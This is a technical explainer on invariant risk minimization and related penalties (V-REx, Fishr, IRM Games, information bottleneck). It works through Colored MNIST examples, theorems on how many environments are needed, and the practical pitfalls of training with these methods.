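If the loss is convex, as the logistic loss is, the derivative is zero exactly when 1 is the best multiplier. A positive derivative means that smaller outputs would lower the loss, so the predictor is overconfident in that environment, while a negative derivative means that it is underconfident. The penalty is zero only if the predictor is neither overconfident nor underconfident in any environment.

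One training step looks like this:

```
total = 0
for each environment e:
    draw two separate random batches, A and B, from e
    w = 1.0                      # never updated
    loss_A = average loss of w × network(A)
    loss_B = average loss of w × network(B)
    g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
    g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
    total += (loss_A + loss_B) / 2 + λ × g_A × g_B
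change the network's parameters to reduce total
```

The penalty uses two batches because the derivative from one batch is a noisy estimate, and squaring it would, on average, add the variance of the noise to the penalty. Multiplying two independent estimates avoids this because their errors cancel on average in the product. The last line differentiates g_A and g_B again with respect to the network's parameters, so the software must record how it calculated them.

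For finetuning, the network in this code is the pretrained model with its new head. The only extra information the method needs is which environment each example came from.

### The penalty on coloured digits

For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the multiplier is the average of −m × σ(−m), where m is an example's margin. Consider the predictor that uses only colour and outputs the pooled log-odds, +1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. It behaves as if colour were wrong 15% of the time. In an environment where colour is actually wrong with probability q, the average simplifies to

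derivative = 1.73 × (q − 0.15).

The derivative is about +0.087 in the first environment, where q is 0.2, because the predictor is too confident in colour. It is about −0.087 in the second, where q is 0.1, because the predictor is not confident enough. Only outputs of zero would make both derivatives zero for this predictor. A predictor that uses only shape, with outputs of ±1.10, is wrong in 25% of cases in both environments. This matches the error rate its confidence implies, so both derivatives are zero.

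| Predictor | Loss, summed over the two environments | Derivatives | Summed penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.845 | +0.087 and −0.087 | 0.0150 |
| Shape only | 1.125 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape, as ERM combines them | 0.709 | +0.058 and −0.058 | 0.0067 |
| Always undecided | 1.386 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Using shape instead of colour raises the loss by 0.279 and lowers the penalty by 0.0150 × λ, so shape has the lower total when λ is greater than about 19. At λ = 1, which someone might use by default, the penalty is far too weak to stop colour from having the lower total.

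With unlimited data, ERM would learn a predictor that combines colour and shape. This predictor has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone. Shape alone has a lower objective than this combined predictor only when λ is greater than about 62.

Even then, a predictor trained with IRMv1 would still give colour some weight. Adding a small weight ε on colour to the shape-only predictor lowers the summed loss by about 0.5 × ε and raises the penalty term by only about 0.07 × λ × ε². When ε is small enough, the fall in loss is always larger than the rise in the penalty term. If the weight on shape stays fixed, the best ε is about 3.5/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. A weight this small affects only the predictor's confidence, and the decision still follows shape.

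Wang, He and Cui (2026) found the same pattern in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, which compares invariance penalties in a simplified model where the weight on each feature is the product of two parameters. Some penalties remove a spurious feature entirely at a finite strength, but IRMv1 mainly shrinks its weight without reaching zero. Their theory also predicts that the spurious feature's influence need not fall steadily as λ increases and may drop sharply at large values, and they observed such irregular paths in their experiments.

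These thresholds assume unlimited data and compare a few fixed predictors, so they are not a guide to setting λ for a real network. Ramé and colleagues report that the published Colored MNIST experiment used a λ of about 91,257, applied after 190 training steps. These settings came from a random search over 50 trials.

### IRM's results

Arjovsky and colleagues also trained their Colored MNIST network with IRMv1. The table sets the result beside the earlier ones.

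| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal shape-only predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 raised test accuracy by almost 50 percentage points, to within about six points of the network trained on greyscale images. Its lower training accuracy is expected, because shape alone can predict the label at most 75% of the time. But a predictor that ignores colour should score about the same on both sets, as the greyscale network does. IRMv1's gap of about four points suggests that it still relied somewhat on colour.

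Arjovsky and colleagues checked the invariance by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. The IRMv1 curves were much closer together than the ERM curves, but they diverged at extreme outputs. Few images produce such outputs, so training probably had too little data there to detect differences between environments.

Kamath and colleagues analysed the task without sampling error by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Under the squared loss, the exact constraint with a single multiplier selects the shape-only predictor, as intended. When the colours reverse, this predictor's loss stays at 0.375, while the ERM predictor's loss rises to 0.985. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, so ERM does worse than ignoring the image.

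Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the linear example, with ten causes and ten effects of Y and three training environments. In some versions, they scrambled the variables so that each input mixed causes and effects, or added a hidden variable that influenced all the others. IRMv1 recovered the correct weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. Its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most versions, while invariant causal prediction rejected most of the true causes.

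All of these are artificial tasks whose designers knew that the spurious correlation would change. When it does not change, invariance lowers accuracy. Gu and colleagues give an example with cows and camels in which 95% of the animals have their usual background in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background because its reliability varies. This is best if every background might be reversed, but in a new environment where more than half of the animals have their usual background, using the background could improve the predictions. In 2026, Lopez-Paz described the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited.

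### The linear theorem

IRM is meant to do well in new environments, but it can check for invariance only in the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance carries over to new environments under certain conditions. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden core features, plus noise that has zero mean and is independent of those features. Hidden spurious features may be correlated in any way with the core features and the noise. The model sees only a linear mixture of the core and spurious features, and it must be possible to recover the core features from that mixture.

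Let d be the number of input variables and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If a linear representation gives an invariant predictor in the training environments, it also does so in all other environments, provided that the number of training environments is greater than

d − r + d/r

and that they are diverse enough. The first part, d − r, is the number of directions that the representation discards, so the theorem asks for roughly one environment per discarded direction. With 100 input variables, a representation that keeps 90 directions needs 12 environments, one that keeps 50 needs 53, and one that keeps a single direction needs 200. For images with thousands of pixels, the requirement could run into the thousands.

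The diversity condition, called *linear general position*, requires the environments to differ in enough independent ways. Arjovsky and colleagues show that environments with arbitrary correlations between their inputs almost always meet it. Random halves of one dataset do not meet it, because both halves come from the same distribution.

Splitting a single dataset by a recorded property can produce useful environments. Peters and colleagues show that the relation between the target and its causes stays the same across these environments if the property is not an effect of the target, for instance because it was determined before the target. Splitting by an effect of the target can create new spurious correlations and make the relation differ between environments.

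The theorem does not cover neural networks because, as Lu and colleagues note, it requires both the representation and the classifier to be linear. It does not cover even the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, because a random label flip is not independent noise added to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a nonlinear version but could not find a suitable definition of diversity. They suggest that two environments were enough for the coloured digits because the average label for given features can match in both only if the representation has extracted the core feature.

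## When the invariance guarantee fails

IRM's linear theorem guarantees that invariance extends to new environments only under conditions that real data may not meet. Some objections to IRM concern the principle itself, so they would remain even if the constrained problem were solved exactly with unlimited data. Addressing them requires different data or a further assumption. Other objections concern only IRMv1, the penalised version, and a better penalty could address them.

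### Too few environments

The number of environments is the first thing to check, because no training method can make up for a shortage of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label is +1 or −1, and each hidden feature equals the label times some mean, plus normally distributed noise. The mean and the amount of noise are the same in every environment for core features but vary for spurious ones. The learner sees a linear mixture from which all the features can be recovered.

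*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proved that, apart from degenerate cases, exact IRM with a linear representation finds the best predictor based on core features alone if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. For large inputs, this is far fewer environments than the original theorem requires. If 784 pixels mix ten core and ten spurious features, a representation that keeps ten directions needs 853 environments by the original formula but only 11 by the new one. With ten or fewer environments, the exact IRM solution relies on spurious features, because some predictor that uses them satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best core-only predictor.

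An example with two spurious features, colour and background, shows how this happens. Shape has a mean of 1 everywhere, and all the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The other means are invented.

| Environment | Mean of colour | Mean of background | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Possible third training environment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
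| Test environment | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Neither colour nor background is invariant, but their sum has the same relation to the label in the first two environments. IRM would therefore use the sum as well as shape. The resulting predictor is 99% accurate in training, compared with 84% for shape alone, but only 7% accurate in the test environment. Adding the third environment solves the problem, because no weighted combination of colour and background has the same mean in all three.

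This is an objection to the principle, because shape, the sum and the label have exactly the same joint distribution in the first two environments, so no penalty on these features could rule out the sum. Lopez-Paz, who defends the principle, compares a test of invariance to seeking a second clinical opinion, but a second opinion adds little if both doctors rely on the same faulty scan. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors.

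Two environments are sometimes enough. Kamath and colleagues considered families of environments described by a few parameters, such as the error rate of colour. If there are finitely many inputs and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters (a strong form of smoothness), almost any two environments have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. This result covers a two-bit version of the coloured digits. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because the reliability of shape could stay fixed across the training environments but change beyond them.

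Inspecting a dataset does not reveal how many spurious features it has. If the suspect feature is known, its correlation with the label is easy to calculate in each environment and should differ clearly between them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, builds its environments with different correlation strengths for this reason. If the feature is unknown, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a diagnostic that uses the features of a preliminary ERM model to assess whether the environments expose spurious variation. A good result would show that the environments differ in something the model represents, but they might still differ in too few ways.

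### Predictors that look invariant only on familiar data

For linear representations, having enough training environments can guarantee invariance because each new environment rules out some of the remaining feature combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this argument fails for nonlinear representations. They constructed a predictor that uses only the core features when an input's spurious features lie close to those of a training environment, and behaves like the ERM predictor otherwise.

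Almost all the training data lie in the region where the predictor matches the ideal one, so its invariance penalty is tiny. The share of training data outside this region shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. With 100 spurious features and one choice of the region's size, that share is at most e^(−12.5), or about four examples in a million. A training set of 60,000 images would probably contain no example on which the two predictors differ. In a sufficiently different environment, however, the predictor matches ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong.

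The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The danger is smaller when the colours of the digits are reversed, because this creates no unfamiliar images. It is greater when a new environment contains colours or backgrounds that the training data lack, and unlabelled images from that environment are enough to check whether it does.

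### Where IRMv1 differs from IRM

Even with suitable environments, IRMv1 can favour a predictor that exact IRM would reject. Kamath and colleagues showed this using the two-bit version of the coloured digits, in which the label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label with probability α, and colour differs from it with probability β, which varies between environments.

In the original task, α is 0.25 and the single-multiplier condition selects the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed α to 0.1 and used training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25, which made shape a better clue than colour. The table gives each predictor's weights and its loss, which is half the average squared error. In the last column, β is 0.9.

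| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Restricting the classifier to one multiplier makes the predictor rely on colour more than the ERM predictor does. IRMv1 moves from the first row towards the third as λ grows, so a stronger penalty increases the reliance on colour.

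Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied a short derivation. Let the weights be w₁ on shape and w₂ on colour, and write s = 1 − 2α and c = 1 − 2β. The multiplier 1 is optimal when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂sc = w₁s + w₂c.

This has to hold for two different values of c. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂s = w₂. One way to satisfy this is w₂ = 0, which gives the shape predictor and the zero predictor. The other is

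w₁ = 1/(2s), w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4s²)).

These extra solutions exist only if s² is greater than ½, so shape must disagree with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). The original task, with 25% of its labels flipped, is outside this range, but many datasets with cleaner labels would be inside it.

The extra predictor passes because its errors in confidence cancel out. The next table compares its output with the average label when shape indicates +1.

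| Colour indicates | Predictor's output | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The predictor is overconfident when the clues agree and underconfident when they conflict. A single multiplier scales all the outputs up or down together, and neither change would lower the loss in either environment. An unrestricted classifier could correct the two outputs separately, but it would need different corrections in each environment, so exact IRM rejects the predictor. Adding environments does not help, because the same predictor satisfies the single-multiplier condition for every β. It also has a lower loss than the shape predictor as long as β is below 0.28 in all the training environments.

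The practical damage is smaller than the losses suggest. All three trained predictors in the first table follow shape whenever the clues conflict, so they differ only in confidence, and each is correct 90% of the time even with the colours reversed. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, but IRMv1 had lost the clear advantage it had on the original task. With the logistic loss, the theoretical problem arises only when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time, and it was generally harder to see in trained networks.

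IRMv1 also tolerates small violations of invariance, which is a problem when the training environments are too similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that the penalty can be small in very similar training environments but large in test environments. On the original digits, relying on shape gave a lower objective than relying on colour alone once λ exceeded about 19. If colour were wrong 16% and 14% of the time in the two training environments, instead of 20% and 10%, λ would have to exceed about 460.

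Raising λ is also risky with finite data, as Kamath and colleagues found. They took three environments in which the single-multiplier condition selects the shape predictor, and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. After this change, no useful predictor satisfied the condition exactly. As λ grew, IRMv1 at first behaved as before, then switched abruptly to the predictor that always outputs zero. A user can recognise this failure because the output no longer favours either class for any image.

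Solving the exact problem would avoid these faults, but it can still select the wrong predictor when several are invariant. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each have an invariant relation to the label. One predictor's loss is always 0.47, while the other's is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, although its loss approaches 0.5 in the worst environment, no better than always outputting zero. This is a fault in the principle, since IRM requires the best classifier to be the same in every environment but allows its loss to vary.

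### How colour came to predict the label

Whether IRM has any advantage over ERM depends on the source of the spurious correlation. Ahuja and colleagues (2020) distinguish *covariate shift*, in which the mix of images changes but the chance of each label for a given image does not, from shifts in which that chance changes too. Photographers who prefer to photograph cows on grass cause a covariate shift. The original Colored MNIST has the second kind of shift, because its colours are copied from the noisy labels.

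Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as the data grow, and they need similar amounts of data. Let H be the number of candidate predictors, L the largest possible loss, ν the permitted excess loss and δ the permitted chance of failure. When H is large, the number of examples that guarantees success is

ERM: (8L²/ν²) × ln(2H/δ)

IRM: (8L²/ν²) × ln(4H/δ).

With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the second figure is only 4% higher than the first.

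When colour is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using colour however much data it is trained on. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for linear and polynomial models, approximate IRM comes close to the predictor that ignores colour. By their bound, halving the distance to that predictor takes up to 16 times as many examples. The number of environments must also grow with the number of inputs n, at a rate of nᵖ for polynomials of degree p.

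They tested these predictions by training networks from scratch on four versions of Colored MNIST. The first is the original task, and the second creates the correlation by selecting images. In the third, the *confounded* version, colour indicates whether the label was flipped, so it helps only in combination with the digit. The fourth, the hybrid version, mixes this rule with the original one. The table gives errors in the test environment.

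| Source of the correlation | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of images | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Colour copies the noisy label | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Colour indicates label flips | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

More data solved most of the problem for both methods when the correlation came from selection. On the other versions, ERM barely improved, while IRM's error fell substantially. But IRM's accuracy stayed close to chance on the confounded version, and it had no clear advantage on the original task until the training set reached 10,000 images. Someone finetuning on a few thousand images might therefore see no benefit even where IRM should work better in theory, although a pretrained model might need fewer images.

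IRM's advantage also depended on the choice of λ. In the 2020 experiments, every candidate value was at least 10,000. In their 2021 paper, Ahuja and colleagues let λ range from 0.1 to 18,000. When they chose λ by accuracy in the training environments, IRM scored 16.5% on the original task, about the same as ERM. When they chose it using labelled images from the test environment, IRM scored 67.0%.

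The 2020 paper suggests training a separate ERM model on each environment to tell which situation applies. If the environments overlap and the models disagree strongly, the models are probably relying on spurious correlations, and IRM may help. The comparison should use predicted probabilities, not just labels. On the original Colored MNIST, ideal models for the two environments would both give a green 7 the label 0, but with different confidence. In the selection version, the digit determines the label, so the models would agree once they had enough data. Small samples also cause disagreement, and the user can estimate how much by comparing models trained on random halves of one environment.

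Overlap matters because comparing environments requires similar examples in both. If one environment contains photographs of birds and the other contains sketches, and their core features end up in different parts of the representation, Ahuja and colleagues expect no advantage from IRM.

### Core features that determine the label

In most hand-labelled datasets, the core features completely determine the label, and the invariance principle is then too weak to rule out reliance on spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a two-feature example, based on the four-corner data of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which shape always equals the label and colour usually does. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0.9 on colour makes no errors in any environment. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss counts only errors, even with infinitely many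 environments.

The weight on colour causes errors only if colours are stronger in new data than in training. With these weights, an increase of more than about 11% is enough. Ahuja and colleagues proved the general version for linear classification with clearly separated classes. They showed that ERM and IRM both succeed if the new data contain only combinations of core and spurious features that occurred in training, but both fail if the spurious features can take new values.

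In classification, no algorithm can guarantee success if the core features can also take values not seen in training. Many boundaries separate the training classes perfectly, and the training data don't determine which of them is right for the new values. In linear regression, however, IRM's guarantee does not need the old and new data to overlap.

To rule out colour, Ahuja and colleagues added an *information bottleneck*. Among the invariant predictors with a low enough loss, it selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value.

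| What the representation keeps | Training errors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0% | 1.47 bits |
| Shape only | 0% | 1 bit |
| Colour only | 10% | 1 bit |

Keeping colour as well as shape adds 0.47 bits and does not reduce the errors, so the bottleneck selects shape alone, without using the environments. With noisy labels, colour can be both simpler and more accurate than shape. The bottleneck would then select colour, so invariance is still necessary. A dataset may also need both the bottleneck and invariance, for instance if one spurious feature is a noisy copy of the shape and another is a noisy copy of the final label.

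Entropy is hard to calculate for a network, so the practical method adds γ times the variance of the representation to the IRMv1 objective. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy, so limiting the variance also limits the entropy. The variance penalty also speeds up training. In the two-feature example with ERM, by the time the penalty had reduced the weight on colour to 0.1% of the weight on shape, the ratio without the penalty would still have been at least 9%.

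Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on the original coloured digits task and on a ten-class version with clean labels. For the original task, they chose the penalty strengths using labelled data from the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy, clean labels and ten classes | Accuracy, original task |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 50.2% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 67.0% |
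| IRM with bottleneck | 71.8% | 67.7% |

The bottleneck helps when the labels are clean and the invariance penalty helps when they are noisy, which fits the theory. But a network trained without the colour correlation scored 99.0% on the ten-class task, so the bottleneck closed less than a third of the gap. On the original task, adding the bottleneck to ERM only raised accuracy to chance.

If the spurious feature is known and removable, a user can estimate how informative the core features are by training a model without it. For example, if a model trained on greyscale images is close to 100% accurate on new ones, shape almost determines the label. Lower accuracy is harder to interpret, because the labels may be noisy or the model may not have learned shape well.

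Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the IRM and bottleneck penalties when the user does not know which case applies. One of their own tests is evidence against making this the default. In a linear version of the cows and camels problem, the background features were 100 times as large as the animal features. With three training environments, adding the bottleneck to either ERM or IRM reduced the test error to zero. With six, the error was 2% for ERM with the bottleneck and 43% for IRM with the bottleneck.

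## Making an invariance penalty train, and the methods that followed

The predictor that minimises the IRMv1 objective can be the wrong one, but many runs fail before this matters because gradient descent never gets near the minimum. Whether it gets there depends heavily on what the network has learned before the penalty takes effect.

### The published settings

The random search behind the published Colored MNIST result chose other hyperparameters besides the penalty's weight and starting step. Ramé and colleagues list the main values.

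| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | Low for 190 steps, then 91,257 | Lets the network learn useful features, then forces it to choose among them |
| Training length | 501 steps | Leaves about 310 steps with the penalty at full strength |
| Batch size | 25,000 images, a whole environment | Removes the noise of small batches from the derivative |
| Learning rate | 0.00049, with Adam | Sets the size of each step |
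| Weight decay | 0.0011 | Discourages large weights, and so the memorising of individual labels |

At the switch at step 190, the penalty term for the ideal ERM predictor jumps to about 610, more than 800 times the loss. From then on, the network mostly reduces the penalty, and the classification loss has little influence.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* is an independent version of the code on GitHub. Working from the method's description alone, its developer could not find settings that made training stable, and then discovered that the original code raises the penalty in one jump instead of gradually. The developer concluded that training must effectively begin as ERM.

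The λ value of 91,257 does not carry over to other tasks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* uses a λ of 1,000,000 for coloured digits with a ResNet-18 and 1 for two collections of photographs and drawings.

### Why the penalty cannot come first

A newly initialised network outputs values close to zero for every image, so its IRMv1 penalty is already almost zero. For a predictor that uses only shape and outputs +k or −k, the derivative in the penalty on Colored MNIST is k × (σ(k) − 0.75) in both environments. This derivative is zero at k = 0, where the predictor gives both classes equal probability, and at k ≈ 1.10, where its confidence matches its 75% accuracy.

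| Output size k | Loss, summed over the two environments | Penalty × 91,257 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.339 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 1.198 | 742 |
| 0.8 | 1.142 | 421 |
| 1.10 | 1.125 | 0 |

A network that raises all its outputs together must therefore cross a barrier of more than 700 to lower its loss by 0.26, so gradient descent will push the outputs back to zero instead.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how an initial phase of ERM affects nine training methods, including IRMv1, on Colored MNIST. They trained networks with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs (passes through the training data), then applied each method with five different penalty weights. With no ERM phase, all nine methods failed at every weight. An ERM phase helped, but the best length differed between methods, and too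 long a phase could lower test accuracy by more than 20%.

IRMv1 reached a best test accuracy of 54.0% from a random start and 68.9% after an initial phase of ERM training. A network trained without the colours scored 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight, the length of the ERM phase and the stopping point, so these figures are optimistic. Tuning the method this way requires labelled data from the new environment.

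They also trained networks on digits without colour first, so that each method would start from a solution that didn't rely on colour. They then applied each method with the largest penalty weight in its search range. Test accuracy fell as training continued, because the networks began to rely on colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties are either too weak to keep the network at its starting solution or can also be satisfied by spurious solutions, like those that Kamath and colleagues found. Memorising labels is another possible cause, since it can reduce both the loss and the penalty.

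### Starting from a pretrained model

When a pretrained model gets a new head, its first outputs are close to zero, and a strong penalty from the first step could keep them there. Training the head with the ordinary loss first avoids this and also reduces the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. This ERM phase should probably be short, because a head that has long relied on colour may be hard to shift away from it.

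The features themselves may matter more than the schedule. Zhang and colleagues built a representation that contained both colour and shape, in three steps:

1. Train one network with ERM and divide the images into those it classifies correctly and those it does not.
2. Train a second network to do well on both groups at once, which it cannot do by using the same features as the first.
3. Train a third network to reproduce the answers of both.

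They then froze the third network's features and trained only a new last layer with each penalty. Six methods reached 68.4% to 70.4% on Colored MNIST, while ERM on the same features reached 35.6%. The penalty was still necessary here, but choosing between existing features was much easier than learning them under the penalty.

The result was different on Camelyon17, a set of real tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. IRMv1 scored 69.6% with frozen features from ERM and 78.0% with frozen features built in the way just described. ERM scored 78.2% with the latter features, so the improvement came from the features, and the invariance penalty added nothing. These experiments did not use large general-purpose pretrained models, but they suggest that someone finetuning such a model should first check that its frozen features contain the core feature.

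### Recognising a failed run

The easiest failure to recognise is the collapse to a constant predictor, which Kamath and colleagues found at large λ. Accuracy on two balanced classes is then about 50%, and the logistic loss in each environment is close to 0.693 (ln 2). The penalty is also close to zero, so a plot of the penalty alone would suggest that training had succeeded.

A model can also have a low penalty and still rely on colour. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* tracked IRMv1 over the last 50 epochs of training on coloured digits. The penalty approached zero, but test accuracy stayed below that of two modified versions whose penalties remained higher. The paper proves that if the summed training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the derivative changes with the multiplier.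 A network that fits its training images almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

If a network has memorised the labels and gives every training image a margin of 10, the derivative is about −0.0005 in each environment. Even at λ = 91,257, the penalty adds only about 0.04 to the loss. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows that IRM reduces to ERM when the network overfits. It reports that IRM methods performed much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data, and proposes estimating the penalty from a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one.

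Overfitting is a particular danger in finetuning, which often trains a large network on a small dataset. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues finetuned had fitted almost all its training images, so an invariance penalty calculated on them would have been close to zero. Calculating the penalty on held-out images from each training environment gives a more reliable measure of invariance.

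Results can also vary widely between random seeds, so a single good run is weak evidence that the settings work. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) ran IRM ten times on coloured digits and obtained a mean test accuracy of 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On coloured pictures of clothing, the mean was 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points.

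### V-REx and equal losses

Krueger and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, V-REx, replaces IRMv1's derivative with the variance of the loss across environments:

minimise: average of R^e + λ × variance of R^e.

On the coloured digits, a predictor that uses only colour has a loss of 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second. A shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.56 in both, so its penalty is zero.

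The gradient shows how this differs from minimising the loss in the worst environment. As Zhang and colleagues point out, V-REx multiplies the gradient of environment e by

1 + 2λ × (R^e − average loss),

which can be negative. For the colour predictor at λ = 10,000, these factors are about +1,700 and −1,700. Training therefore lowers the loss in the harder environment and deliberately raises it in the easier one. A method that only gives extra weight to the worst environment never does the latter.

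V-REx assumes that the core feature predicts the label equally well in every environment. This is false in the linear example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM, where the correct predictor's squared error is twice as large in one environment as in the other. In that example, both the average loss and the variance penalty favour the spurious variable. The same could happen with images if one source had less careful annotators or blurrier photographs than another. IRM's condition allows the noise to differ between environments.

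V-REx also inspired the two modified penalties in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. One of them, v-IRMv1, squares the derivative for each image before averaging, which gives a number J^e for each environment. It then uses

Σₑ J^e + γ × variance of J^e

as the penalty. With a ResNet-18 on coloured digits, ERM reached 30.9%, IRMv1 64.7% and v-IRMv1 68.1%, with model selection based on data from the test environment. With a small network, the improvement over IRMv1 was only 0.2 points. The new penalty also measures something other than invariance. For the ideal shape-only predictor, J^e is about 0.23 in each environment, because errors on individual images no longer cancel.

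### IRM Games and the equilibrium between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* removes the penalty altogether. Each of the E environments has its own classifier w^e, and the predictor uses their average. The environments form the players of a game, in which each adjusts only its own classifier to reduce its own loss. An equilibrium is a state in which no environment can improve by changing its classifier alone:

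w^e minimises R^e((1/E) × [w̄^e + the sum of the other classifiers] ∘ Φ) over all w̄^e, for every e.

Ahuja and colleagues proved that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. The main step is short. Suppose the average classifier is not the best one for environment e, and w′ would be better. The environment can then set its own classifier to

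E × w′ − the sum of the other classifiers,

which makes the average equal to w′. An environment with such an option was not at equilibrium. The result covers nonlinear classifiers, so the method does not need IRMv1's restriction to a single multiplier.

An equilibrium is hard to reach. Ahuja and colleagues updated each environment's classifier in turn, and training oscillated as one environment's update increased the reliance on colour and the other's reduced it. On coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied heavily on colour, and about 75%, when it relied on colour much less.

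In one version of the method, F-IRM, the representation is simply the whole image. A theorem by Ahuja and colleagues implies that this version has no equilibrium on coloured digits if the classifiers are flexible enough. The chance of each label for a given coloured digit differs between the two environments, so no single classifier on the whole image is best in both. The useful predictor appears only temporarily during training. They stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they had chosen by looking at the accuracy plot. Choosing the threshold this way requires knowing that the less accurate predictor is the better one.

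F-IRM reached 59.9% accuracy on the coloured digits, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. A second version, which also learned the representation, reached 49.1%. Both varied less between runs than IRM did in the same experiments, but neither had a higher average accuracy on this task.

### Fishr and the variance of gradients

Fishr, which Ramé and colleagues introduced, compares how individual images would change the network. For each image, training computes a gradient, one number for every weight. Let v^e be the variance of these gradients over the images in environment e, calculated separately for each weight, and let v be the average of v^e over environments. The penalty is

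(1/E) × Σₑ ‖v^e − v‖².

The gradients in the last layer explain why this discourages the use of colour. The layer's bias, a constant added to the output, has a gradient equal to the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this gradient is the mean squared error, so matching it across environments is V-REx with squared error as the loss. For a weight attached to a feature z, the gradient is the same error multiplied by z. If z is 1 for red digits and 0 for green ones, Fishr compares the errors on red digits alone. Fishr therefore compares the errors for each feature separately, while V-REx compares only the total error. Like V-REx, Fishr has difficulty when some environments have noisier labels than others.

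Training with Fishr reduced the squared difference between the two environments' losses on coloured digits from 0.01 to about 0.000004. The method also takes little extra computation if it uses only the gradients of the last layer. It added 2.7% to the training time of a ResNet-50 on one dataset of photographs and drawings.

### Total variation and rare examples

Lai and Wang (2024) connected IRM to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. The resulting method replaces the square in IRMv1's penalty with an absolute value:

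λ × average over environments of |dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1|.

The change matters most close to the solution, where IRMv1's squared penalty is almost flat and so leaves some weight on colour. With the shape weight fixed, a small colour weight ε raises the sum of the two absolute derivatives by about 0.38ε. The loss also falls in proportion to ε, so a λ of about 1.4 is enough to stop the model from using colour again. If the shape weight can adjust to offset part of the penalty, λ must be about 10. However, the absolute value has a kink at zero, so the gradient changes abruptly where training should settle.

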